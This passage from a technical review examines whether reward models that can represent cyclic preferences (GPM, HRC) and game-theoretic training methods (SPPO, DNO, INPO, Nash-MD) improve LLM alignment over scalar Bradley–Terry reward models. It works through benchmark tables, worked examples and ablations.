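Both papers also tested their models on RewardBench, where the model has to prefer a good response to a bad one. Huang and colleagues added RewardBench 2, where it has to pick the good response out of four. They trained new scalar models and GPMs for comparison. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the number of values per response in brackets:

| Benchmark and base model | Source | Scalar | GPM (2) | GPM (4) | HRC (2+1) | HRC (4+1) |
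|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.9 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 57.6 | 57.1 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.1 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.4 | – | – |
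| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.4 | 91.6 | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues also tried six and eight numbers per response. They report GPM scores of 82.3% with Gemma-2B, 7.4 points above the scalar model, and 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B, 1.3 points above it. However, each score is the best of four GPMs. Neither paper tests a model like PairRM that takes both responses as input.

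Most of GPM's large lead with Gemma-2B comes from a weak scalar baseline. When Huang and colleagues trained their own scalar model from Gemma-2B, it scored 4.9 points higher than Zhang and colleagues' version, while GPM's scores barely changed, so the two-number GPM's lead fell from 5.5 points to 1.2. One possible reason for the higher scalar score is that Huang and colleagues divided every model's output by 0.1 during training, which makes small differences in output count for more. Zhang and colleagues describe this step only for GPM.

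Neither paper reports repeated training runs or error bars for these results. The percentages on RewardBench 2 imply that its six domains have between 102 and 495 prompts each, so the choice of prompts alone gives each average a standard error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points. Some of this error cancels when two models are tested on the same prompts, but the averages alone aren't enough to calculate how much.

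Huang and colleagues emphasize HRC's lead in the Ties domain, where several answers are equally correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, HRC scored 74.5% and the scalar model 73.5%, a difference of one prompt out of 102. In mathematics, HRC with two numbers plus a score scored 4.4 points lower than the scalar model.

Small changes to HRC's design also shift its average score by about as much as the reported gains. Removing the prompt-dependent weights from the smaller HRC lowered its score with Gemma-2B by 1.1 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, a larger HRC without the limit on vector length scored highest, at 71.3%, although Huang and colleagues had included that limit to improve the model.

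These variants provide some evidence that HRC's advantage is real. All eight versions trained from Gemma-2B beat the scalar model on RewardBench 2, as did seven of the eight trained from Llama-3.1-8B. However, each set of eight has only one scalar model as its baseline, so an unlucky training run for that model would make all eight look better by comparison. HRC probably brings a small improvement, but its size is uncertain.

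### Better predictions without cycles

Even if the improvement is real, it may have nothing to do with cycles. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 mark certain responses as correct, and a scalar model could get full marks by giving those responses the highest scores. In the Ties domain, too, it would only need to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. A model that predicted a cycle between a correct answer and two incorrect ones would lose marks.

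The training data contained no cycles either, because both papers used versions of the Skywork preference data, which has only one pair of responses per prompt.

Improvement is more likely to come from preferences that are transitive but not additive, as in the earlier 55% and 95% example, where a scalar model wrongly ranks B above A. GPM can represent all three win rates exactly with the vectors $A = (0.2, 0)$, $B = (1.47, 1)$ and $C = (-1.47, 1)$. These give the required log-odds of 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C, and 2.94 for B over C. (If the vectors must have length one, as in the main version of GPM, four numbers per response are enough.) GPM would therefore predict these preferences better than the scalar model, even though there is no cycle.

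HRC's "cyclic" term has the same ambiguity. Huang and colleagues base HRC on a theorem that splits log-odds into a difference in scores and a remainder. Each response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, including itself, and the remainder is whatever the scores don't explain. They call the remainder cyclic, but it can be large when preferences contain no cycle. The table applies the split to the worked cycle from the previous section and to the transitive example above:

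| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Scores of A, B, C | Remainder at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked cycle | 90% | 60% | 60% | 0.60, −0.60, 0 | 1.00 |
| Transitive example | 55% | 95% | 45% | 0.13, 0.91, −1.05 | 0.98 |

The remainder is almost the same size in both cases. It measures how far preferences depart from additive log-odds, so a large "cyclic" term in a trained HRC wouldn't show that people's preferences form cycles.

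In practice, HRC's cyclic term doesn't even isolate this remainder. It would do so only if the response vectors averaged to zero, but Huang and colleagues report an average of about $(0.13, -0.51)$ for one HRC trained from Gemma-2B. The length of that average is 0.53, on a scale where 0 means that the vectors cancel out and 1 means that they all point the same way. To see why this matters, write each vector as the average $\mathbf{m}$ plus a deviation, so that $\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}'$ and $\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{b}'$. Then

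$$\mathbf{a}^\top W \mathbf{b} = \big(\mathbf{a}'^\top W \mathbf{m} - \mathbf{b}'^\top W \mathbf{m}\big) + \mathbf{a}'^\top W \mathbf{b}'.$$

Like the Bradley–Terry part of the model, the part in brackets is a difference between two scores, one for each response. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic term may capture some transitive signal.

A better way of training scalar models might produce the same gains. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, not predict exact win rates. They propose training a classifier to predict whether each response will win or lose, which still gives each response a single score but doesn't use the Bradley–Terry formula. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues compare their models only with Bradley–Terry models,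 so we can't tell from their results whether the problem is the single score or the way Bradley–Terry training fits it.

### How to test whether cycles matter

One useful experiment would be to train a version of GPM that cannot represent cycles. Bertrand and colleagues prove that when the two-number formula produces no cycle, one can rewrite the vectors so that every second number is positive. The formula then becomes

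$$a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1 = a_2 b_2 \left(\frac{a_1}{a_2} - \frac{b_1}{b_2}\right).$$

The ratio of the two numbers puts the responses in a single order, while the factor $a_2 b_2$ makes some comparisons more decisive than others. A GPM whose second number must be positive can therefore represent some non-additive preferences, but no cycles. If this restricted GPM matched the unrestricted two-number GPM on a benchmark, cycles could not explain GPM's lead over the scalar model.

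A direct test would need prompts with confirmed cycles that the models had not seen in training. Researchers would collect repeated judgments of all three pairs in many triples of responses, use some of the judgments to find the cycles, and use the rest to score the models, so that chance cycles don't count in a model's favor. A cycle with 60% win rates would require about 240 judgments per pair, which would make the test expensive with human raters.

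In the confirmed cycles, a model that had learned when cycles occur should beat the scalar model's limit of two pairs out of three, without predicting cycles in triples where the judges' preferences are transitive. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues ran such a test. (Both also used their models to train policies, but a policy can improve for reasons unrelated to cycles.)

Models that can represent cycles can gain little accuracy if cycles are as rare as existing measurements suggest. Studies of language model judges imply that between 0.25% and 6% of triples are cyclic. A scalar model must get one pair wrong in each cyclic triple, which at those rates amounts to 0.1% to 2% of all pairs. Some of the measured cycles are probably noise, which would make the possible gain even smaller.

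## What do game-theoretic training methods do, and where could cycles enter?

Nash-MD, SPPO, DNO and INPO all train a policy by repeating a loop in which the policy generates responses, a preference oracle compares them, and an update makes the winners more likely. A preference cycle can affect the result only if the oracle can represent it and the update uses the comparisons that contain it. In theory, all four methods meet both conditions. The versions of DNO and INPO that researchers ran mostly don't, because DNO's oracle gives each response a score and INPO trains on a single pair of responses per prompt.

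### One update, four methods

In their exact form, the methods share one update. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of round $t$, and let $P(y \succ \pi)$ be the chance that response $y$ beats a random response from policy $\pi$. For each prompt, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi_{\text{opp}})}{\beta}\right).$$

The update starts from a base policy $\tilde\pi_t$ and raises the probability of responses that often beat an opponent $\pi_{\text{opp}}$. A larger $\beta$ means a smaller step. The update is the closed-form solution from the opening section with a win rate in place of the reward.

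The methods differ in the base and the opponent. In SPPO and DNO, both are the current policy. INPO and Nash-MD use a base that mixes the current policy with the reference policy,

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\lambda},$$

which pulls the policy back toward the reference in every round. INPO's opponent is still the current policy, while Nash-MD's opponent is the mixture itself.

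Nobody can compute this update exactly, because it involves every response the model could write. The practical version of Nash-MD by Munos and colleagues replaces it with many small steps. The current policy writes one response $y$, the mixture writes another response $y'$, and a pairwise preference model returns the probability that $y$ wins. Training then moves the policy's parameters along

$$\left(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) \nabla \log \pi(y),$$

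where $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. A response that wins more than half the time becomes more likely, unless the policy already gives it much more often than the reference policy does. Each step uses one comparison, but over many steps a response's wins and losses average out to its win rate against the opponent. Nash-MD doesn't filter the pairs, so close comparisons count too.

### What one round keeps of a cycle

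Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, compute the win rates explicitly. For each prompt, SPPO samples $K$ responses from the current policy, and a pairwise preference model, PairRM in their experiments, estimates the probability of a win for every pair. SPPO averages each response's results into one win rate $\hat P(y \succ \pi_t)$ and minimises

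$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2$$

over the sampled responses. The logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability changes therefore moves toward a multiple of the response's win rate minus one half. A response that wins half the time should keep its probability.

Suppose the policy samples five responses. A, B and C form the cycle from the earlier worked example, and D and E are weaker. Each cell gives how often the row's response beats the column's, and $\beta$ is 0.1:

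| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Target for the log-ratio | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 80% | 90% | 70% | +2.0 | 7.4 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 58% | +0.8 | 2.2 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 64% | +1.4 | 4.1 |
| D | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 36% | −1.4 | 0.25 |
| E | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 22% | −2.8 | 0.06 |

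The update favours A most, although C beats A. The cycle can't be detected from the averages. If A instead beat B 70% of the time, A beat C 60% and C beat B 60%, preferences would be transitive, but every average in the table would be the same, and so would SPPO's update.

This loss is hard to avoid in a single round. A policy is a list of probabilities, one per response, so any update has to reduce the comparisons to one number per response. The Nash policy is also such a list, and what matters is whether the method reaches it over several rounds.

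SPPO also makes an approximation unrelated to cycles. The exact update rescales the new probabilities to add up to 100%, which requires a sum over all responses. Wu and colleagues avoid this sum by subtracting one half from each response's win rate, which is exact only if every response wins half its comparisons. If the five responses above were the only ones possible and started at 20% each, SPPO's targets would add up to 280%. The exact update would lower B from 20% to 16%, while SPPO's target for B would be above 40%.

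### What later rounds recover

The usual reply to this loss is that the win rates change as the policy changes. The next table shows the results of applying the exact update three times, first with the cyclic preferences and then with the transitive ones that have the same averages. It omits D and E because they soon become negligible.

| | A (cyclic) | B (cyclic) | C (cyclic) | A (transitive) | B (transitive) | C (transitive) |
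|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After round 1 | 53% | 16% | 29% | 53% | 16% | 29% |
| After round 2 | 63% | 2% | 35% | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| After round 3 | 43% | 0.2% | 57% | 92% | 0.5% | 7% |

The two cases are indistinguishable in the first round but differ in the second. A now makes up more than half of the policy's answers, so an answer's win rate depends more on whether it beats A. C's win rate against the new policy is 54% in the cyclic case and 47% in the transitive case. By the third round of the cyclic case, C has overtaken A.

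With steps this large, though, the cyclic policy keeps swinging around the cycle, as it did under IPO in the earlier example, instead of approaching the Nash policy.

A more serious problem with this reply is that it assumes the same prompt comes back in each round, which often isn't true in practice. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) splits its prompts into three separate sets and uses one per round. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also uses new prompts in each round. Under either scheme, no prompt reaches the second round in the table.

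The policy could still learn about cycles that recur across prompts. For example, if people's preferences among brief, detailed and cautious answers form a similar cycle on many prompts, the policy can learn about that cycle from the second round's prompts, even though the first round's averages hid it. But a cycle that depends on the content of three particular responses affects only one round, where it has the same effect as a ranking.

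A changing opponent can also help when preferences are transitive. In their summarisation experiments, Munos and colleagues trained one policy only against the fixed reference policy. Another policy, trained against a mixture with a small share of the reference, beat the first in 84% of comparisons judged by a large language model. The same judge preferred every trained policy to the reference policy in 94% to 99% of comparisons. When an opponent loses that often, comparisons with it give little information about which of two good responses is better. A stronger opponent would be more informative even if no preferences were cyclic.

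### How DNO and INPO choose their pairs

The exact version of DNO uses the same average win rates as SPPO, but fits the difference between two responses' win rates. The practical version, DNO-Prct, gets its preferences from GPT-4-Turbo's scores instead. For each prompt, the policy writes five responses and GPT-4-Turbo writes a sixth. GPT-4-Turbo then scores all six side by side on a six-point scale, using a rubric that covers qualities such as correctness and conciseness.

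Rosset and colleagues turn the scores into pairs. The preferred response must score 5 or 6, and the other must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the preferred response came from the policy. They then train with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference policy.

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) calls GPT-4 a "best-effort general preference model" because it compares several responses at once, so a response's score can depend on its competitors. But GPT-4 still gives each response one score per reading, so the training pairs for a prompt can't form a cycle, and neither can pairs built from UltraFeedback's ratings. The improvement in DNO's policies therefore didn't come from handling cycles.

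The DPO loss discards further information. In the example with five responses, the target difference between the log-ratios of A and B under exact DNO would be 1.2, because their average win rates are 12 points apart and $\beta$ is 0.1. The DPO loss has no such target and keeps falling as the difference grows. Rosset and colleagues justify using it by keeping only pairs with a large gap in quality. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, who built their own version of DNO-Prct in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), point out that a large gap on a rubric isn't necessarily a large gap in win rates.

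INPO takes a different route. The oracle only has to pick a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ from two responses, and the loss is

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\tilde\pi_t(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\tilde\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Every winner gets the same target, whether the win was narrow or clear. This works because a response that wins narrowly will also lose often when the oracle judges similar pairs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that, on average, minimising this loss gives the exact update without estimating win rates. As in SPPO, each round retains only the average win rate of each response.

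The proof requires both responses to be random samples from the current policy, which the paper describes as crucial, but the experiments choose the two responses through a knockout tournament. For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses, which are compared in four pairs. Further rounds among the four winners find the best response, and rounds among the four losers find the worst. INPO then trains only on these two, provided that the best also wins their direct comparison. This takes 11 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 28.

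If the top responses form a cycle, the tournament draw decides which one wins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three reach the semifinals with a weaker response, D. If the preference model always picks the response that is more likely to win, whichever member of the cycle meets D wins the tournament. For example, if C meets D, A beats B in the other semifinal and then loses to C in the final. INPO then pairs the winner with the worst of the eight responses, so it never trains on the comparisons among A, B and C.

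Both DNO's margin filter and INPO's tournament favour pairs with a clear difference in quality. Studies of language model judges found most cycles among responses of similar quality, so the filters tend to remove the comparisons where cycles are most common. That may do little harm when the preferences in a cycle are close to 50–50. But INPO's tournament would also hide a cycle among the top responses in which each beat the next 90% of the time.

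### Which guarantees survive in practice

Theorems about these methods prove either average convergence or last-iterate convergence. Average convergence means that a mixture of the policies from all rounds approaches the Nash policy, while the individual policies may keep circling it. Last-iterate convergence means that the latest policy approaches the Nash policy.

The convergence guarantees for SPPO and DNO apply only to a mixture of the policies from all training rounds. For SPPO, Wu and colleagues prove that an opponent's best possible advantage over this mixture shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, if the steps get smaller as the planned number of rounds grows and the model can represent each exact update. To use the mixture, a developer would have to store every policy and pick one at random for each answer. Rosset and colleagues consider this unrealistic and return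 the policy that does best on validation data. Tsai and colleagues didn't evaluate the mixture either.

DNO also guarantees that each exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time. This doesn't rule out cycling, because a policy that moves from A to C to B and back to A in the worked cycle beats its predecessor at every step.

Nash-MD and INPO have last-iterate guarantees, for the version of the Nash policy with KL penalties. For Nash-MD, the theorem bounds the KL divergence from the Nash policy to the latest policy by

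$$\frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}.$$

INPO's bound has the same form, with a constant at least four times as large. Neither bound is very informative about a short training run. With $\tau = 0.1$, the KL divergence from the Nash policy to the reference policy can't exceed 5, so training starts at most that far from the Nash policy. After INPO's three rounds, the theorem's upper bound on the divergence is at least 640, and it would take more than 600 rounds to drop below 5. INPO may converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that.

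The theorems also assume exact updates. Nash-MD's proof treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every response, but updating a neural network changes the probabilities of many responses at once. Munos and colleagues also can't sample exactly from the mixture of the two policies, so they approximate it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. DNO-Prct is the furthest from its theory because it uses rubric scores, filtered pairs and the DPO loss, and Tsai and colleagues state that the theory's guarantees don't apply to it.

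Since 2024, researchers have proposed many successors, some of which aim for last-iterate convergence with a better update. The extragradient method EGPO, by Zhou and colleagues, takes a trial step, measures how often responses win against the resulting policy, and uses those win rates for the real step. Tsai and colleagues also list optimistic online mirror descent, a related technique, along with MPO and RSPO. Other later methods include ENPO, MNPO and Inference-Time Nash Alignment. To handle cycles, a method with a better update would still need an oracle that can express them and comparisons that contain them.

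### What else changes along with the objective

These methods differ from a single round of DPO on a fixed dataset in many ways besides their objective:

- The policy writes new responses for the oracle to compare, so the training data matches what the policy currently does.
- Training runs for several rounds. DNO and INPO used three, and DNO's largest experiment used six.
- SPPO and DNO measure movement from the latest policy, which lets the policy drift further from the original model over several rounds.
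- DNO adds responses written by a stronger model, which also scores the candidates.
- DNO and INPO generate several responses per prompt and train mainly on pairs with a clear winner.
- DNO reuses some pairs from earlier rounds, a practice called look-back. It takes up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before, without scoring them again.
- SPPO and INPO can use a pairwise preference model that is simply more accurate than the scalar reward model in the comparison.

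Developers could make nearly all of these changes with a scalar reward model, and some have large effects in DNO, where cycles can't be the reason. For example, the order in which the policy sees its data can matter a great deal. When Rosset and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all three rounds together and trained once from the initial model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 25% to 18%, though the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose.

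Tsai and colleagues removed individual components from their version of DNO, which used GPT-4o as teacher and judge. Without the teacher's responses, the length-controlled win rate fell by 7 points. Without look-back, it was 10 points lower than in a comparable run. In separate runs, they raised the minimum score gap from one point to five. This cut the number of pairs from about 149,000 to 1,800, but the win rate moved by at most 2.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. They acknowledge that they never tested how the method handles intransitive preferences.

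The table summarises where cycles could enter each method:

| Method | Preference oracle | Can the oracle express a cycle? | Can the update use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Pairwise preference model | Yes | Yes, as the opponent changes during training |
| SPPO | Pairwise preference model (PairRM) | Yes | Only over several rounds, since each round uses average win rates |
| DNO, exact | Any preference function | Yes | Only over several rounds |
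| DNO, practical | GPT-4-Turbo's rubric scores | No | No cycle reaches the update |
| INPO, exact | Any preference function | Yes | Only over several rounds |
| INPO, as tested | Pairwise preference model | Yes | Barely, since it trains on one best–worst pair per prompt |
| INPO, as tested | Scalar reward model | No | No cycle reaches the update |

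## How much of the gain remains when a scalar reward model runs in the same training loop?

A scalar reward model in the same training loop usually keeps most of the gain. In the comparisons that come closest to changing only the preference model, it achieves between 60% and 93% of the improvement from the full game-theoretic method. The rest is small enough that better predictions or chance could explain much of it. When researchers deleted preference cycles before training, the resulting policies were at least as good.

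### What the headline figures compare

Most papers on these methods report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is the win rate against a fixed opponent after a statistical correction for length. The reported gains are large:

- INPO raised the rate from 16.0% to 42.6% for a version of Llama-3-8B with supervised fine-tuning only.
- Huang and colleagues combined HRC with a modified SPPO and went from 33.1% to 44.8% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 38.4% to 52.2% with Gemma-2-9B.
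- Tsai and colleagues, who re-implemented DNO independently, went from 31.7% to 45.3% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% with Mistral 7B.

The judges and opponents differ between papers, so the levels aren't comparable.

Each of these figures compares a trained policy with the same model before training, so the gain includes the effects of everything else in the loop, such as fresh responses in every round. Isolating the contribution of cycles requires training a second policy in the same loop with an oracle that can't represent them.

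### The same loop with different preference models

Huang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SPPO for three rounds, with five responses to each prompt and the same settings throughout, and compared three preference models: a scalar model, a GPM with four numbers per response, and an HRC with four numbers plus a score. They trained all three on the same preference data, once starting from Gemma-2B and once from Llama-3.1-8B. A final set of runs used HRC with a changed training schedule.

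The table gives win rates in percent after the third round. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts on which a judge compares the policy with an older version of GPT-4.

| Preference model trained from | Benchmark | Before training | Scalar | GPM | HRC | HRC with schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 33.1 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard | 29.9 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 43.6 | 46.8 |
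| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 33.1 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arena-Hard | 29.9 | 43.7 | 41.2 | 44.6 | 44.7 |

The scalar run achieves 60% of the full method's improvement on AlpacaEval and 65% on Arena-Hard with the smaller preference models, and 85% and 93% with the larger ones. With Gemma-2-9B as the policy, the scalar model raises the score from 38.4% to 48.8%, and HRC with the schedule raises it to 52.2%, so the scalar model achieves about three quarters of the gain without a cyclic term.

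GPM is the most direct test of whether expressing cycles helps, because it does not also use a separate score. It beat the scalar model by 0.2 to 1.2 points in three rows of the table and lost by 2.5 in the fourth. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the GPM policies scored 7.70 and 7.55. The scalar policies scored 8.08 and 7.99, and the untrained model scored 8.07.

HRC without the schedule did better than the scalar model, but its lead nearly vanished when both models were larger. With Gemma-2B, it led by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval and 2.7 on Arena-Hard. With Llama-3.1-8B, it led by 0.1 and 0.9. A larger preference model should be at least as good at learning cycles, so if the lead came from learning cycles, it is odd that it shrank so much. A simpler explanation is that HRC's extra outputs help a weak model predict preferences but add little to a strong one. HRC's lead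 in prediction accuracy on RewardBench 2 was also smaller with the larger model. Replacing the small scalar model with the large one raised the Arena-Hard score by 2.8 points, about as much as replacing it with the small HRC.

Chance could also account for some of these gaps. Huang and colleagues report one result per configuration. If repeated runs vary by about one point, as they did in the experiments on cycle removal described below, the difference between two single runs varies by about 1.4 points.

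### What the schedule adds

With the smaller preference models, the full method gained 16.9 points on Arena-Hard. Training with the scalar reward model accounts for 11.0 of those points, switching to HRC for 2.7, and the schedule for 3.2. The gain can't be split this way for Gemma-2-9B because there was no run with HRC and ordinary SPPO.

The schedule changes the weight of each part of HRC from round to round. In round $t$, the log-odds are the difference between two responses' scores multiplied by $1 + \lambda/\sqrt{t}$, plus the cyclic term multiplied by $1 - \lambda/\sqrt{t}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant.

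The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 1, which is meant to make the policy learn the overall ranking first and the cyclic details later. But this setting gives the cyclic term zero weight in the first round, so the oracle in that round is a scalar reward model with doubled scores. Even in the third and last round, the cyclic term gets less than half its normal weight.

Huang and colleagues also tried other values of $\lambda$ with the larger preference model. Here are four of the nine, with the weights they imply:

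| $\lambda$ | Weight of the scores in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Weight of the cyclic term in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.7% |
| 0 (ordinary SPPO) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% |
| 1 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.9% |
| 2 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.2% |

They conclude that training should start with the ranking and add cycles gradually. The results are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the policy improves when the scores count for more and the cyclic term for less. The strongest evidence for this is the last row, where $\lambda = 2$ gives the cyclic term a negative weight in every round, so whenever it favoured A over B, training counted that as evidence for B. The result was only half a point lower than with ordinary SPPO. The scores outweighed the cyclic term by at least three to one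 in that run, which limits the harm from reversing it, but reversing a valuable signal should still have lowered the result by more.

The first round offers another check, because with $\lambda = 1$ it has no cyclic term. With the smaller preference models, the length-controlled win rate after that round was 40.3%, compared with 39.7% for full HRC and 37.4% for the separately trained scalar model. On Arena-Hard, the win rate was 36.7% without the cyclic term, 39.3% with full HRC and 32.9% with the scalar model. HRC's scores alone therefore beat the separately trained scalar model by about three points on the first benchmark and about four on Arena-Hard.

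One possible reason is that doubling the scores pushes the oracle's win probabilities further from one half, so that a 70% chance of winning becomes 84%. SPPO's target depends on how far a response's win rate is from one half, so the policy takes larger steps. Multiplying an ordinary scalar model's scores by 2, 1.71 and 1.58 in successive rounds would show whether the schedule needs HRC, but nobody seems to have tried this.

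### GPM against a scalar model in earlier runs

The experiments that introduced GPM included a similar comparison, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers trained policies with SPPO and with GPO, a variant that uses a response's average log-odds against the other samples where SPPO uses its average win rate. Before training, the model won 23% of comparisons with or without the length correction. After three rounds, the win rates in percent were:

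| Method | Size of preference model | Scalar, length-controlled | GPM, length-controlled | Scalar, raw | GPM, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 2B | 40.0 | 36.1 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| SPPO | 8B | 42.6 | 39.5 | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| GPO | 2B | 42.2 | 37.7 | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| GPO | 8B | 40.4 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 41.5 |

GPM had a higher raw win rate than the scalar model in all four comparisons, but a lower one in all four after the length correction. Whether GPM helped therefore depends on how one treats longer answers, which the next section covers.

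With a scalar model, the log-odds between two responses are the difference between their scores, so a response's average log-odds are its score minus the average score of the samples. GPO with a scalar model is therefore ordinary reward maximisation, repeated over several rounds. GPO did better than SPPO with the small scalar model and worse with the large one, so these results give no reason to prefer the game-theoretic objective.

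### The same oracle with a different loss

The original INPO experiments vary both the oracle and the training method. They compare INPO with iterative DPO, which also generates new responses in each round and trains on the best and worst of them, but uses the ordinary DPO loss. All runs started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, and both methods followed the same published workflow. Each used a scalar reward model in one run and a pairwise preference model in another:

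| Training method | Oracle | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Scalar | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Pairwise | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Scalar | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Pairwise | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO with the scalar reward model achieved 81% of the full gain on AlpacaEval and 89% on Arena-Hard. It also beat iterative DPO with the same reward model by 9.3 and 10.5 points. A scalar reward model can't represent cyclic preferences, so that lead must come from something other than handling cycles.

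Part of the lead comes from INPO's pull toward the reference policy. Without it, INPO with the scalar model lost 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and 1.1 on Arena-Hard. The loss function may also matter, because INPO's loss targets a fixed gap between winner and loser, while the DPO loss always rewards a larger one. Tuning may also contribute, since the researchers chose INPO's step-size parameter from five values and describe no similar search for iterative DPO.

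The pairwise model added 5.0 and 3.1 points to INPO's scores. Cycles may have contributed, but so may accuracy. The researchers note that earlier work had found the pairwise model more accurate than the scalar one on RewardBench. With iterative DPO, the pairwise model added only 0.2 points on AlpacaEval but 5.4 on Arena-Hard. INPO's knockout tournament also leaves only one pair of responses per prompt, so few cycles could have affected the update.

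The methods differ less when the starting model is already well trained. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, iterative DPO reached 35.4% on AlpacaEval and 37.1% on Arena-Hard, while INPO reached 41.8% and 42.5%. On six academic benchmarks, which test skills such as mathematics and general knowledge, the instruct model averaged 57.8% before further training, 57.2% after iterative DPO, 57.5% after SPPO and 57.9% after INPO.

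### Large gains from a loop without cycles

The practical version of DNO trains on pairs built from rubric scores, so the preferences it trains on cannot form a cycle among a prompt's responses. The results of Tsai and colleagues therefore show how much such a training loop can achieve without cyclic preferences.

Their Llama policy gained 13.6 points over three rounds, rising from 31.7% to 39.0%, 41.6% and then 45.3%. That is more than Huang and colleagues gained with HRC and the schedule on the same starting model, though the two papers used different judges and opponents. Ordinary DPO, with three passes over a fixed dataset rated by GPT-4, achieved 39% of the 13.6-point gain, reaching 37.0%.

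The oracle's identity mattered too. When a larger open model from the same family replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, the final gain was 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral. (GPT-4o was also the judge in the evaluation, so part of the difference may reflect its taste for answers like its own.)

Tsai and colleagues then changed parts of the pair construction one at a time, in a separate set of runs with Llama:

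| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| No responses from the teacher (GPT-4o) | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Teacher's response always marked as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Only pairs in which the teacher's response won | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% |

Two of these changes prevent the policy from learning from its own answers when they beat the teacher's. Always marking the teacher's response as the winner labels those answers as losers, and keeping only pairs that the teacher's response won removes the pairs they won. The run without old pairs started from a different checkpoint, so the 10-point loss in the previous section is a fairer measure of that change.

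Each of the four changes lowered the length-controlled score by 6 to 10 points, which is more than switching from a scalar model to HRC moved it in any row of the earlier table. None of the four is related to cycles. Changing the number of samples per prompt between one and seven moved the score by at most 2.1 points.

However, each result comes from a single run, and the losses nearly disappear in the raw win rates, except when only the teacher's wins remain. The results show that such details can matter as much as the preference model, but they don't reliably measure the size of the effects.

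The baselines also give reason for caution when comparing methods. In the same study, SPPO ended at 31.3% and online DPO at 29.9%, both below the untrained model's 31.7%. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusions about either method, because they tried only two learning rates and did no other tuning. The choice between those two rates alone changed win rates against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 points. Huang and colleagues improved the same Llama model by seven points with SPPO, even with a scalar reward. Someone who read only one of these papers could therefore reach opposite views of SPPO, depending on which one they read.

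### Removing the cycles before training

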